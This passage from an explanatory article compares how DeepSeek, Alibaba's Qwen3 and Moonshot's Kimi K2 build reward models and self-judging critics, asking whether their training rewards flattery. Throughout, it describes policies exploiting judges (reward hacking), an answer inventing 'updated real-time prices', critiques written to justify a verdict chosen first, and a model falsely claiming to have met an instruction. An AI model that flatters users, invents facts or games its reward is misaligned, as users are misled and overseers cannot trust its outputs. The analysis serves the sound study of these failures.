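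Liu and colleagues also argue that using more votes can improve results as much as using a larger model. On RewardBench, the 27-billion-parameter judge scored 88.5 with 32 votes, about the same as the 88.4 that a judge based on the 671-billion-parameter V3 scored with a single judgement. With eight filtered votes, the smaller judge reached 89.8. However, the researchers trained the larger judges on only 50,000 sampled judgements and skipped the reinforcement learning phase because they lacked computing power, so a fully trained V3 judge might well have beaten the smaller one.

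All of these results come from choosing among existing answers. The researchers left training a chat model with DeepSeek-GRM to future work, partly because a judge that writes out its reasoning is far slower than a scalar model. The paper therefore doesn't show whether DeepSeek-GRM would be harder for a policy to exploit than R1's reward model.

### A failure that may not be one

The researchers looked at ten wrong verdicts from each benchmark. The principles were mostly sensible. The judge more often went wrong when applying them, for instance because it had to count something or lacked expert knowledge. Sometimes it weighted the principles badly. In a few cases the annotator disagreed with the benchmark's label.

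One published failure bears directly on deference. A user asked for five promising cryptocurrencies with real-time prices, then complained that the prices were wrong. One answer admitted that it had no access to live data and explained where to find it. The second apologized and gave a new table of "updated real-time prices", almost certainly invented. The judge scored the first answer 7 and the second 5. The paper counts this as an error because the benchmark labels the second answer as better.

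DeepSeek-GRM arguably chose the better answer, though not for a very good reason. It gave real-time price accuracy a weight of 30% and scored the new prices well on it, although it had no way to check them. The honest answer won mainly on its guidance and clarity. If the training labels contain similar cases, Self-Principled Critique Tuning would punish the judge for preferring honesty and reward it for finding principles that favor a satisfying but invented answer.

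### Good verdicts with bad reasons

Written critiques would help people check whether a reward model favors flattery, if they gave the real reasons for its scores. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that training can make critiques less reliable. They trained Qwen3 models to write criteria, decide which of two answers was better on each criterion, and then give an overall verdict. When reinforcement learning rewarded only the overall verdict, the model increasingly chose a winner first and then made its decisions on the criteria match. The accuracy of the overall verdict rose from 72.8% to 74.9%, but the accuracy of the decisions on individual criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

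Chen and colleagues reduced the problem by rewarding agreement with a separate model that judged each criterion alone, without seeing the overall verdict. Together with guidance from reference rubrics, this raised the two figures to 76.7% and 65.8%. Another language model did the checking against people's written feedback, so the exact percentages are less certain than their precision suggests.

Self-Principled Critique Tuning also rewards only the final scores, so the same drift could have happened in DeepSeek-GRM. The strong penalty for moving away from the starting model may have limited the drift, but Liu and colleagues don't report measuring it. A judge might prefer an answer because it opens with a compliment, then write that it was "clearer and better organized". Researchers would have to test for this bias by adding a compliment to an otherwise identical answer and checking whether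 the score changed, because the critiques wouldn't reveal it.

### V3.2: a rubric for each prompt

DeepSeek released V3.2 on 1 December 2025. For general tasks, a generative reward model scored the answers, using separate rubrics for each prompt (*DeepSeek-V3.2*, 2025). This sounds similar to DeepSeek-GRM, but DeepSeek-GRM writes its principles after seeing the answers, whereas a rubric for a prompt could be written before the policy answers. Liu and colleagues had suggested writing principles in advance and storing them to make training more efficient. DeepSeek doesn't explain who or what wrote V3.2's rubrics, or whether it used voting.

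DeepSeek also used rubrics in training V3.2 to search the web. Most of the training questions had answers that DeepSeek could verify, but it added some ordinary requests for which searching helps. A generative reward model scored the responses to these requests on several dimensions of quality. DeepSeek says the combination optimizes for both "factual reliability and practical helpfulness", but it doesn't list the dimensions.

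The larger change from R1 is that the judge's preferences could shape the policy for thousands of steps instead of 400. For V3.2, DeepSeek combined reasoning, agent tasks (which involve using tools) and human preferences in a single stage. It says it did this because training on them one after another can make a model forget earlier skills. Post-training cost more than 10% as much as pretraining, compared with less than 0.2% for V3.

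Mixing in programming problems should prevent a decline in programming performance like the one DeepSeek saw in its reward-hacking experiment with R1. But it doesn't stop the policy from exploiting the judge on everyday requests, which have no test cases. DeepSeek evidently trusted its generative reward model enough to use it for much longer, but it reports no experiment like the one with R1 to show whether that trust was justified.

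V3.2's version of GRPO also treats small preferences differently. *DeepSeek-V3.2* gives the advantage as

$$A_i = R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)$$

with no division by the standard deviation. In the earlier example of four correct answers, two of them with a bonus of 0.1 for a compliment, the advantages are now +0.05 and −0.05 instead of +1 and −1. The gap between them is a tenth of the gap between right and wrong answers in an evenly mixed group. Shrinking the bonus to 0.01 now shrinks its effect tenfold as well. A slight taste for compliments would still push the policy in the same direction at every step, but far more weakly.

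The size of the gap between two scores therefore matters more for V3.2 than it did for R1. The reward in Self-Principled Critique Tuning ignores the size of that gap, so if DeepSeek used it to train V3.2's judge, that training would not have stopped the judge from giving a charming answer 9 and a plain one 5.

In its public model card for V3.2, DeepSeek (2026) describes the data for this phase of training as question-and-answer pairs produced by its research team, a small portion of which may be based on user input. The card has nothing on rubrics or on what counts as a good answer.

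### V4: the policy judges its own answers

For V4, DeepSeek stopped using a separate judge for tasks that are hard to verify. The policy that writes the answers also acts as the generative reward model and scores them using rubrics. Reinforcement learning trains both abilities together, so the model's judgements change along with its answers.

DeepSeek says this approach has two advantages. The model uses its reasoning ability when it judges, which according to *DeepSeek-V4* results in "highly robust scoring", and the approach needs only a small, varied set of human annotations. The report gives no measurement to support the robustness claim. It also doesn't describe the reward used to train the judge, so we don't know whether DeepSeek kept the +1 and −1 of the earlier method.

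A judge that improves together with the policy may be harder to fool. R1's reward model stayed the same while the policy improved, which gave the policy time to find the reward model's weak points. A model that can solve a difficult problem is also better placed to notice a mistake in someone else's solution.

Reasoning ability alone is not enough to make a model a good judge, though. Liu and colleagues tested R1 as a judge on 300 RewardBench comparisons. It scored 95.6% on reasoning but only 73.3% on safety and 73.7% on the harder chat pairs. DeepSeek-GRM, which has a far smaller base model, scored 88.0% on the full safety set and 78.3% on the full set of harder chat pairs. V4 may be much better than R1 because it was trained as a judge and R1 was not. But R1's skill at mathematics didn't carry over to the areas where a judge has to weigh how to treat the user.

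The main risk is that the judge shares the policy's biases. Suppose V4's fine-tuning examples often began with "Great idea!" The policy would learn to write such openings, and the same network, acting as judge, might score answers slightly higher for having them. Training on those scores would make the policy write more of them, which would strengthen the judge's bias further. A separate judge can have the same bias, especially if it was trained on similar data, but it doesn't change each time the policy does.

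Human annotations can break this loop only if they cover the judge's preference for flattery. A few hundred pairs in which people preferred the plain answer to the flattering one might be enough to correct it. Annotations mostly about completeness and accuracy would leave it unchanged. A rubric can also help by listing what the answer must contain, but unless it mentions tone, the weight given to tone still depends on the judge. DeepSeek has published neither the annotations nor the rubrics, so outsiders can't tell whether they cover flattery or tone.

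DeepSeek could test for this problem fairly easily by having V4 score pairs of responses that differ only in an opening compliment, at several points in training, and comparing the scores with those of a judge from another company. If V4's scores increasingly favored the compliment and the outside judge's didn't, that would be strong evidence of a loop. V4's weights are public, so other researchers can run part of this test on the finished model, but not on the earlier versions.

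### How the specialists pass on their tastes

These rewards reach V4's users only through the specialist models. To merge the specialists into one model, DeepSeek replaced V3.2's final mixed stage of reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation. The student writes an answer itself, and at every token the training compares its probabilities with those of the specialists. The student learns to reduce the total

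$$L = \sum_i w_i \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{student}} \,\|\, \pi_i)$$

where $\pi_i$ is specialist $i$, $w_i$ is the weight DeepSeek gives it, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the student's probabilities are from the specialist's. It is zero when they are identical.

If the student would start an answer with "Great" 30% of the time and the specialist would do so 5% of the time, the difference at that token is $0.3 \ln(0.3/0.05) + 0.7 \ln(0.7/0.95)$, or about 0.32, counting all other openings as one. Training reduces this difference by making the student less likely to write "Great". If the specialist would write it 60% of the time, training makes the student open with compliments more often. No judge evaluates the answer at this stage, so the student is trained to copy the specialist's mannerisms along with its skills.

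DeepSeek compares the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary, not only the token the student wrote. This takes more computing resources, but DeepSeek chose it because it makes training more stable and the student a more faithful copy of the specialist, including the specialist's habits of style.

DeepSeek intends the student to learn mainly from the specialist that fits the request, such as the coding specialist for a programming question. Rule-based rewards don't depend on compliments, so how the coding specialist opens an answer may come largely from its fine-tuning examples. A specialist trained with a generative reward model would also reflect which answers that model scores highly. V4 could therefore flatter users more when they ask about a poem than about a program, and an average flattery score for the whole model would hide the difference.

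## Qwen3: four training stages and three kinds of reward

By the time of V4, DeepSeek had stopped using scalar reward models, but Alibaba used one in the last training stage of Qwen3, partly to make the model more engaging. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages of post-training. Only Qwen3-32B and the flagship, Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has 235 billion parameters, went through all four. The six smaller models learned by copying larger ones.

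### Two stages of checkable problems

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning on long worked solutions to problems in mathematics, code, logic and science. Every problem comes with a verified answer or a set of software tests. Alibaba used an older chat model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to remove questions that would be hard to check, including requests for general text. It also removed questions that the model could answer without step-by-step reasoning, so the remaining set contains almost nothing like an everyday chat request.

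QwQ-32B, an earlier reasoning model from Alibaba, wrote several solutions to each problem. When it kept failing on a problem, human annotators assessed its answers. Alibaba discarded solutions with wrong final answers, obvious guesses, and solutions whose reasoning didn't match the final answer. It also rejected some for their style, such as those with a lot of repetition or sudden changes of language or tone.

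These filters could affect the model's style before it receives any reward, because a model that imitates the remaining solutions should repeat itself less and mix languages less often. DeepSeek went further with R1 and had people and a language model rewrite reasoning traces in a conversational first-person voice. Alibaba describes no such rewriting, so much of Qwen3's reasoning style probably comes from QwQ-32B. Alibaba used few examples and few training steps to leave the model room to develop during reinforcement learning.

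The second stage is reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems, compared with about 88,000 in R1's reasoning data. Alibaba chose the hardest problems the model could still learn from, leaving out any used in the first stage. It trained with GRPO and sampled many answers per problem. Over 170 steps, the flagship model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 70.1 to 85.1.

Alibaba says it used rule-based rewards widely here, but gives no formula. Like DeepSeek's, these rules neither reward nor penalize compliments. On hard problems, most groups of sampled answers should contain both right and wrong ones, so correctness should often determine which answers are reinforced. Alibaba doesn't mention a reward for keeping reasoning traces in one language, as DeepSeek used for R1. To keep training stable, it kept the entropy (variety) of the model's output steady or slowly rising,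 which may also have helped stop the model from settling on one stock phrasing.

### The first everyday requests

In the third stage, Alibaba again used supervised fine-tuning, with no reward, to teach the model to reason at length (thinking mode) or answer immediately (non-thinking mode), depending on a flag in the prompt. For the thinking mode, the model from the second stage wrote new solutions to the first-stage problems, and Alibaba kept the acceptable ones. The examples for the non-thinking mode covered a much wider range of tasks, including creative writing, role-play, question answering and translation. The training also let users cap the amount of reasoning with a "thinking budget".

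This is the first stage in which the model is trained on many requests that have no correct answer, so it's also the first that gives it much chance to pick up habits of politeness or praise. If the example replies to writing requests often began with "What a lovely idea!", Qwen3 would learn to begin that way. Alibaba doesn't say who or what wrote the example replies.

Alibaba used automatically generated checklists to assess the quality of the examples it gave the model to imitate. These checklists were similar to rubrics, but they weren't applied to answers the model wrote during reinforcement learning. Alibaba hasn't published any of them. A checklist for a cover letter might require the letter to mention the applicant's experience and fit on a page. A reply could meet both criteria and still flatter the user, for example by first congratulating them on an "extraordinary career".

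### What the general stage was meant to improve

The fourth stage, which Alibaba calls General RL, is where rewards for helpfulness and style come in. It covers more than 20 tasks, each with its own scoring criteria, and targets five abilities:

- **Instruction following.** The model should do what the user asks, including any requirements on content, format and length.
- **Format following.** It should switch between thinking and non-thinking modes when told to, and keep its reasoning separate from its answer.
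- **Preference alignment.** For open-ended requests, Alibaba describes the aim as "improving the model's helpfulness, engagement, and style", to give users a more natural and satisfying experience.
- **Agent ability.** The model should use tools correctly. In training, it works through whole tasks in real software environments and gets feedback from the results.
- **Specialized scenarios.** One example is answering from retrieved documents, where rewards favor accurate answers that fit the context, to reduce invented facts.

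DeepSeek told R1's judge to favor helpful, relevant and concise answers, and its instructions included nothing like "engagement". Alibaba doesn't define the term, which might just mean lively writing. But people can also find praise engaging, and a user who asks whether their first novel is ready for publishers may be more satisfied with "yes" than with an accurate list of its problems.

### Rules, reference answers and human preferences

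Alibaba used three kinds of reward in this stage. The first was a rule-based reward for instruction and format following, where a program can count words or check whether the output is a valid table. Alibaba says well-designed rules judge correctness with high precision and prevent problems such as reward hacking. That's plausible for whatever the rule measures, but a policy can still meet a 300-word requirement by adding 100 words of padding.

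For the second kind of reward, Alibaba supplied a reference answer and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct score the policy's response against it. This should discourage the policy from deferring to users on factual questions, because a response that accepts a user's mistake will contradict the reference. Alibaba hasn't published the grading prompt, so it isn't clear whether a friendly opening could raise the score of an otherwise identical response.

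The third reward comes from the scalar model, which Alibaba trained on human preference data. It needs no reference answer, so it can score almost any request, and Alibaba says it improves engagement and helpfulness. It has the most influence on style of the three rewards, but outsiders know the least about it. Alibaba doesn't say how many comparisons the data contains, who made them, or whether it balanced the data for length, as DeepSeek did with the 66,000 pairs it used to train R1's helpfulness model.

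Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* gives Alibaba credit for describing its training stages and their objectives, but none for the instructions it gives to people who produce training data. It also cites the privacy policy of Qwen Chat, Alibaba's chatbot, which lets the company use de-identified user content to improve its models. Some preference data could therefore have come from ordinary users, though Alibaba hasn't said whether any did. Users' idea of a good answer may differ from a trained annotator's.

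Qwen3's reward model learned from people's choices, so any fondness for praise among the annotators can affect the reward more directly than it could with R1, where V3 compared the answers. The annotators' choices could also discourage flattery if Alibaba told them to prefer candid answers.

*Qwen3 Technical Report* contains no explicit rule against flattery, praise or sycophancy. One of the 20-odd sets of scoring criteria could include such a rule, but Alibaba hasn't published them.

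### A wedding speech under the three rewards

Suppose a user pastes in a 20-minute wedding speech and writes, "I think the guests will love it. Is it ready? Please answer in 80 words or fewer." A program can check the word limit. Whether the speech is ready is a matter of judgement, so there is no reference answer, and the scalar reward model has to score everything else.

One reply calls the speech deeply moving and says it's ready. Another advises cutting it to five minutes and keeping the story about the canoe. If annotators choose the flattering reply in 60% of such comparisons, a reward model that fits their choices will score it about 0.4 higher. Alibaba doesn't explain how it combines its rewards or whether it used GRPO in this stage. The table assumes that it used GRPO and added the scores.

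| Reply | Word-limit rule | Preference score | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering, 70 words | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | +1.30 |
| Candid, 70 words | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | +0.56 |
| Flattering, 95 words | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.56 |
| Candid, 95 words | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.30 |

At this point the word limit affects the reward more than the flattery does, and the short candid reply still has a positive advantage. But a policy soon learns to keep to a word limit. Once all four replies, two flattering and two candid, are within the limit, the flattering ones have an advantage of +1 and the candid ones −1. The limit can't penalize flattery, because a six-word compliment easily fits within it.

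The scalar reward model could penalize candid replies. If annotators chose the candid reply 60% of the time, the model would instead reward candor, and training would make Qwen3 blunter. The result depends on preference data that only Alibaba has seen.

Reference-based grading would apply if the user asked a factual question, such as whether the speech is right to put the first Moon landing in 1968. With "1969" as the reference answer, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct should mark down a reply that confirms 1968. It would have no obvious reason to mark down a reply that praised the speech and then corrected the date.

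### What each stage changed

Alibaba tested Qwen3-32B after the second, third and fourth stages. The table shows some of the results. CounterFactQA, LengthCtrl and ToolUse are Alibaba's internal tests.

| Test | Thinking, stage 2 | Thinking, stage 3 | Thinking, stage 4 | Non-thinking, stage 3 | Non-thinking, stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (general tasks) | 68.6 | 70.9 | 74.9 | 57.1 | 59.8 |
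| Arena-Hard (chat, scored by a judge model) | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 | 88.5 | 92.8 |
| CounterFactQA (questions with false premises) | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 | 64.3 | 66.4 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 | 78.4 | 83.2 |
| LengthCtrl (writing to a set length) | 62.6 | 70.6 | 73.5 | 84.9 | 87.3 |
| ToolUse (calling tools) | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 | 73.2 | 86.5 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 | 28.5 | 31.0 |
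| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 | 31.1 | 31.3 |

The general stage improved tool use most, by 15.1 points in thinking mode. On Arena-Hard, it added a little over four points in each mode, much less than the 16.7 points R1 gained in its final stage. Qwen3-32B had less room to improve because it already scored 89.4 in thinking mode and 88.5 in non-thinking mode before the general stage. The four-point gain can't all be credited to the preference reward, because the same stage also trained instruction following and other skills that would affect a judge's verdicts.

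CounterFactQA is the closest thing in these results to a test of deference. Its questions assume something untrue, and the model has to notice this and avoid making up an answer. This puts less social pressure on the model than a user who insists on being right. Qwen3-32B improved by 17.7 points in thinking mode over the two stages, and most of the gain came from fine-tuning in the third stage, without any reward. If the score is the percentage of questions handled correctly, the finished model still accepted the false premise, or failed in some other way, about a third of the time.

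None of Alibaba's published tests measures flattery, but one pattern in the flagship's results would fit a model trained to please a judge. In non-thinking mode, it scored 96.1 on Arena-Hard, while DeepSeek-V3, the best of the four models Alibaba compared it with, scored 85.5. Yet it had the lowest score of the five, 83.2, on IFEval, which checks whether an answer follows precise instructions. This doesn't prove that the flagship's style raised its Arena-Hard score. It also did best of the five on MATH-500, so some of its Arena-Hard lead may reflect better answers to hard questions.

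In thinking mode, Qwen3 got slightly worse at mathematics and programming. From the second stage to the fourth, its AIME score fell by 2.4 points and its LiveCodeBench score by 2.7. Alibaba suspects that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialized skills, and says it accepted the loss to make the model more versatile. When R1's programming results fell during DeepSeek's experiment with the helpfulness reward, DeepSeek interpreted the fall as a sign of reward hacking. Reward hacking can't explain most of Qwen3's loss on AIME, because 1.9 of the 2.4 points were lost in the third stage, which used no reward. The other half point could easily be chance. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen3 lost 1.2 points in the third stage and 1.5 in the fourth.

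### Smaller models copy the larger ones

Alibaba trained the smaller Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, by distillation rather than through the four-stage sequence. They first learned to reproduce answers that larger models had written in both modes. Then each small model wrote its own answers, and training moved its probabilities towards those of Qwen3-32B or the flagship. DeepSeek later used a similar method to merge V4's specialists.

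The main attraction was cost. Alibaba took an 8-billion-parameter model that had finished the first phase of distillation and continued its training in two ways, using only mathematics and programming questions:

| Further training of the 8B model | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 42.0 | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| Distillation on its own answers | 74.4 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

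Distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning in about a tenth of the computing time. Alibaba also reports that distillation widened the range of problems the model could solve at least once in 64 attempts, while reinforcement learning did not. The evidence for this is weak, because the model solved only one more problem out of 30 on each of the two AIME sets.

Through distillation, the small models learn the larger models' style without being trained directly on the scalar reward model's scores. If the preference reward taught Qwen3-32B to open with compliments, a student trained on its probabilities would tend to do the same. Similar rates of flattery in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B therefore wouldn't be two independent results. How much everyday style the students learned also depends on the distillation prompts, which Alibaba doesn't describe.

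A small model may not pick up its teacher's level of deference as closely as its phrasing. It can easily copy an opening phrase, but it has to know the facts to correct a user's mistake. On MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, the smallest Qwen3 model scored 55.6 in thinking mode and the flagship scored 92.7. The smallest model could well accept more false claims than its teacher, even if the two sounded alike.

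### Later models and fewer details

Alibaba has published much less about the rewards for later models. Digital Today reported that when Alibaba introduced Qwen3-Max-Thinking, it listed human preference alignment among the areas that had improved with larger-scale reinforcement learning. This was also the goal of Qwen3's general stage, but Alibaba's statement doesn't describe the method used for the newer model.

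In its February 2026 announcement, *Qwen3.5*, Alibaba Cloud attributes most of the model's post-training gains to a large expansion of reinforcement learning tasks and environments. It says it focused on making the environments harder and more general rather than optimizing for particular metrics. The announcement gives no details of a preference reward, rubric or grader, and leaves further results to an "upcoming technical report".

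Alibaba tested Qwen3 on Arena-Hard and two writing benchmarks, but the language results for Qwen3.5 omit all three and include many tests of agents, search and coding. A program can often check whether a model completed such tasks, so rule-based rewards may have become more important. Alibaba could still have used a scalar reward model for ordinary conversation.

For Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba again credits scaling reinforcement learning environments and computing power together. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* says the company published no technical report or model card when the model launched in August 2026, and lists the training data and methods as undisclosed. There was therefore no published account of what counted as a good answer in its training.

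Qwen4 is too recent for firm conclusions about its rewards. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 and kept its weights closed (Stan, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, 2026), so outside researchers can measure its behavior only through Alibaba's own services. They can run the smaller Qwen4-35B-A3B themselves, because Alibaba has released its weights (TechNode, *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context*, 2026). If Alibaba again trained its smaller models by distillation, tests of Qwen4-35B-A3B could give some indication of a larger model's style.

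## Kimi K2: a model that ranks its own answers against a rubric

Alibaba has not published the preference data behind Qwen3's reward model. Moonshot AI, which released Kimi K2 in July 2025, disclosed more about what it wanted from open-ended answers. Its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), gives several of the criteria K2 uses to compare its own answers to requests for a poem, advice or an opinion. For mathematics, code and other tasks with a checkable result, programs and specialized judge models provide the reward.

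K2 learned a way of talking to users during supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning. Moonshot used an earlier model, K1.5, and several in-house specialist models to write candidate answers. Language models or people then judged the answers and filtered out the weak ones. Any courtesies common in K1.5's answers could have carried over to K2 unless the judges objected to them.

### A gym for checkable tasks

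Moonshot calls its collection of tasks with checkable results the Verifiable Rewards Gym. It includes mathematics and science questions, Sudoku, riddles, Morse code, competition programming and real software problems from GitHub, with test suites to check the code. Moonshot used the fine-tuned model's success rate to choose mathematics, science and logic problems of moderate difficulty, because a model learns little from problems that are too easy or too hard. For safety, one model writes prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, another responds, and a judge uses a rubric to decide whether the attack worked.

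Two parts of the gym deal with a kind of honesty, and one of them is instruction following. A user might ask for a 150-word description of a kettle that a ten-year-old would understand. A program can count the words, and a judge model decides whether a child could follow the text. A policy might learn to add "I have kept the language simple enough for a ten-year-old" to a description full of jargon, and the judge might accept the claim without checking it. Moonshot therefore added what it calls a hack-check layer, which looks for false claims of having followed an instruction. Shan and Shao describe the same kind of false claim. Moonshot doesn't explain how the layer works or how often it caught anything.

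The other part is faithfulness, for which Moonshot trained a judge model to check each sentence of an answer for factual claims that the context doesn't support. If a user pastes in a ferry timetable and K2 replies that the last boat leaves at 21:40 and often sells out in August, the judge should accept the time and flag the claim about August.

This reward discourages the model from making up facts, but it may do little to stop it from accepting a user's false claims. The user's message is part of the context, so if the user writes that the crossing takes two hours when it takes four, a reply that repeats "two hours" is in some sense supported. Moonshot hasn't specified what it counted as evidence, so it is unclear whether the judge would flag that reply.

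On FACTS Grounding, which measures whether answers stick to a supplied document, K2 scored 88.5, while DeepSeek-V3-0324 (the March 2025 update of V3) scored 68.3 and Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 68.5. Moonshot modeled the faithfulness judge used in K2's training on FACTS Grounding's evaluation method, so some of the 20-point lead may come from training against a very similar test. On FaithJudge, which uses a different judge, K2's lead was smaller. It scored 92.6, compared with 83.4 for DeepSeek and 75.7 for Qwen3.

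### The actor and the critic

For requests without a checkable result, K2 acts as both actor, writing several answers to a prompt, and critic, comparing them in pairs to rank them. Moonshot trained K2 for the critic's role during supervised fine-tuning, using a mix of public and in-house preference datasets. It isn't clear from the report whether the actor and critic remained a single network during reinforcement learning.

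The critic applies a combination of three sets of rubrics:

- **Core rubrics** express what Moonshot considers the basic values of its assistant. There are three, and Moonshot has published all of them.
- **Prescriptive rubrics** are meant to stop reward hacking. The two published ones forbid opening compliments and passages that explain why the answer is good.
- **Human-written rubrics** come from Moonshot's data team and apply to particular kinds of request. Moonshot hasn't published these.

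Moonshot says that it can make some of the rubrics mandatory, but that K2, acting as the critic, "retains the flexibility to weigh them against its internal priors". Moonshot doesn't say which rubrics are mandatory, and its wording could mean that K2 may weigh even those.

The priors are the preferences K2 learned in earlier training, including from the preference datasets. If those datasets favored flattery, the rubrics would have to overcome it. Some freedom in applying the rubrics is still useful, because a critic that followed "be succinct" to the letter would rank a two-line bedtime story above a full-length one.

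### Three values that can conflict

Under the first core rubric, "Clarity and Relevance", an answer should be succinct but fully meet the user's need. It should avoid unnecessary detail and long lists, and if the user wants a choice between options, it should make one.

Under "Conversational Fluency and Engagement", a good reply does more than answer the question. It may add a relevant observation, ask a follow-up question where that helps, and match its tone to the situation, such as by being empathetic or formal. Alibaba also wanted Qwen3 to be engaging but didn't define the term. Moonshot defines it as engagement with the topic and the conversation, which makes it harder to interpret as a request for praise.

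The third rubric, "Objective and Grounded Interaction", penalizes unwarranted flattery and excessive praise of the user or what the user wrote. It also penalizes metacommentary, meaning remarks about the request itself, such as how unusual it is.

Suppose a user says that dumplings made from a grandmother's recipe keep falling apart in the water, and asks whether to add an egg or rest the dough for longer. The best reply for clarity might be "Rest the dough for longer, at least half an hour." The best reply for engagement might add that badly sealed edges also cause this and ask how thinly the user rolls the dough. The extra sentences might solve the problem, or they might be the unnecessary detail that the clarity rubric is meant to remove. The third rubric would rule out "What a lovely way to honor your grandmother!" and "This is a charming mix of cooking and family history", but it gives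 little guidance on whether to mention the sealed edges.

Empathy and neutrality are harder to reconcile. A user might share a eulogy for their father and ask for help shortening it. The reply "Your love for him comes through in every line" has a suitable tone for a grieving person under the engagement rubric, but it also praises the user's writing, and the third rubric calls for a respectful but neutral reply. Because that rubric includes the word "unwarranted", the critic could accept the praise if it judges it deserved. Moonshot publishes no weights for the three rubrics, so the result depends on the critic's judgement and on any human-written rubric for such requests.

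None of the three criteria explicitly requires the answer to be true. The definition of "objective" is about tone and staying on task. If a user asks which of Shakespeare's novels to read first, the reply "Start with *Macbeth*, which is short and fast" is succinct, friendly and free of flattery, but it leaves the user believing that Shakespeare wrote novels. Moonshot lists factuality among the aims of the self-critique system, and a competent critic would probably prefer a reply that points out that Shakespeare wrote plays. But that preference would have to come from the critic's earlier training or from the unpublished rubrics.

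### The training objective

K2 doesn't use GRPO. It uses a formula that Moonshot developed for K1.5, in which the policy again writes $K$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_K$ to each prompt $x$. Training minimizes

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(r(x,y_i) - \bar r(x) - \tau \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $r(x,y_i)$ is the reward for answer $i$, and $\bar r(x)$ is the average reward in its group. The policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ generated the answers, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy being trained. The logarithm is positive if an answer has become more likely, negative if it has become less likely, and zero if its probability is unchanged. The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly training limits changes to the policy, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is an average over prompts.

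The squared term is zero when

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)} = e^{(r(x,y_i) - \bar r(x))/\tau}$$

so the formula gives each answer a target. In a group with two right answers (reward 1) and two wrong ones (reward 0), each reward differs from the average by 0.5. If $\tau$ were 0.5, training would try to make the right answers about 2.7 times as likely and the wrong ones 0.37 times as likely. With $\tau = 5$ the targets would be only 1.1 and 0.9. Moonshot hasn't published its value, and a single update moves the policy only part of the way.

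The report also leaves out how the critic's ranking becomes the number $r$. This matters a good deal for style. Two simple conversions, neither of them confirmed, would give these results for four answers:

| Rank | Comparisons won | Reward as share of wins | Difference from average | Reward for the winner only | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | +0.50 | 1 | +0.75 |
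| 2 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | +0.17 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | −0.17 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0 of 3 | 0.00 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.25 |

Like the version of GRPO that DeepSeek later used for V3.2, K2's formula doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a reward difference of 0.1 points has only a small effect. A ranking discards the size of a preference, however, so even a slight preference can produce a large difference in reward. If four wedding toasts are equally good and the critic very slightly prefers the ones without an opening compliment, the top toast still gets +0.50 under the first conversion, as much as a right answer to a hard mathematics problem. The rubric's rule against flattery would then have its full effect even where the critic could barely tell the answers apart, and so would any hidden preference in the critic's priors. Allowing ties would weaken both effects, but Moonshot doesn't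 mention them.

Ranking also requires some variety among the answers. If all four toasts open with "What a beautiful occasion!", the critic can't favor a different opening. Moonshot made the policy's sampling more random at the start of training, especially for creative writing and complex reasoning, and reduced the randomness later. It did this to help the policy discover better strategies, but the randomness should also have produced more unusual openings for the critic to reward.

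Two additions to the training objective also affected style. One penalized answers that exceeded a length limit. The other trained K2 on hand-selected examples throughout reinforcement learning, so that it wouldn't forget what they had taught it. If those examples had a plain style, K2 would have become plainer even with a different rubric.

### Whether mathematics can teach taste

R1's helpfulness model stayed fixed, but Moonshot keeps updating K2's critic during training, using the policy's latest answers to tasks from the gym. The report doesn't give the details of the update, but presumably the critic learns to rank a solution that passes the tests above one that fails. Moonshot says this grounds the critic's more subjective judgements in verifiable data and improves its judgement on tasks without a checkable result.

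Part of this is plausible, because many open-ended answers contain details that are either right or wrong. A critic trained to find errors in proofs may also detect that an essay on the French Revolution puts the execution of Louis XVI before the storming of the Bastille, or that a travel plan has someone in two cities on the same evening.

It's much less clear why these updates should improve the critic's taste. The critic can't learn from mathematics problems which of two toasts is more moving, or whether praise for a eulogy is warranted. Tricks that work only in open-ended writing, such as a sentimental last line, may never appear in answers to gym tasks, in which case the updates wouldn't train the critic to discount them. And if correct solutions in the gym tend to be shorter or sound more certain, the critic might start to favor those qualities in poems and advice, even where they don't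 make the writing better.

The earlier results from DeepSeek's researchers are mixed on whether learning mathematics helps a model judge chat answers. DeepSeek-GRM judged them less well without mathematics in its training data, but R1 was not a good judge of them despite its mathematical skill.

Moonshot reports no experiment that would settle whether K2's critic develops better taste as it keeps learning. An obvious test would be to train the policy twice, once with a critic that keeps learning and once with a frozen copy, then compare how both critics and people rank pairs of toasts or poems. Ideally, the pairs would contain no factual errors, because otherwise a critic that had only become better at spotting mistakes would seem to have better taste.

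### Strong writing scores

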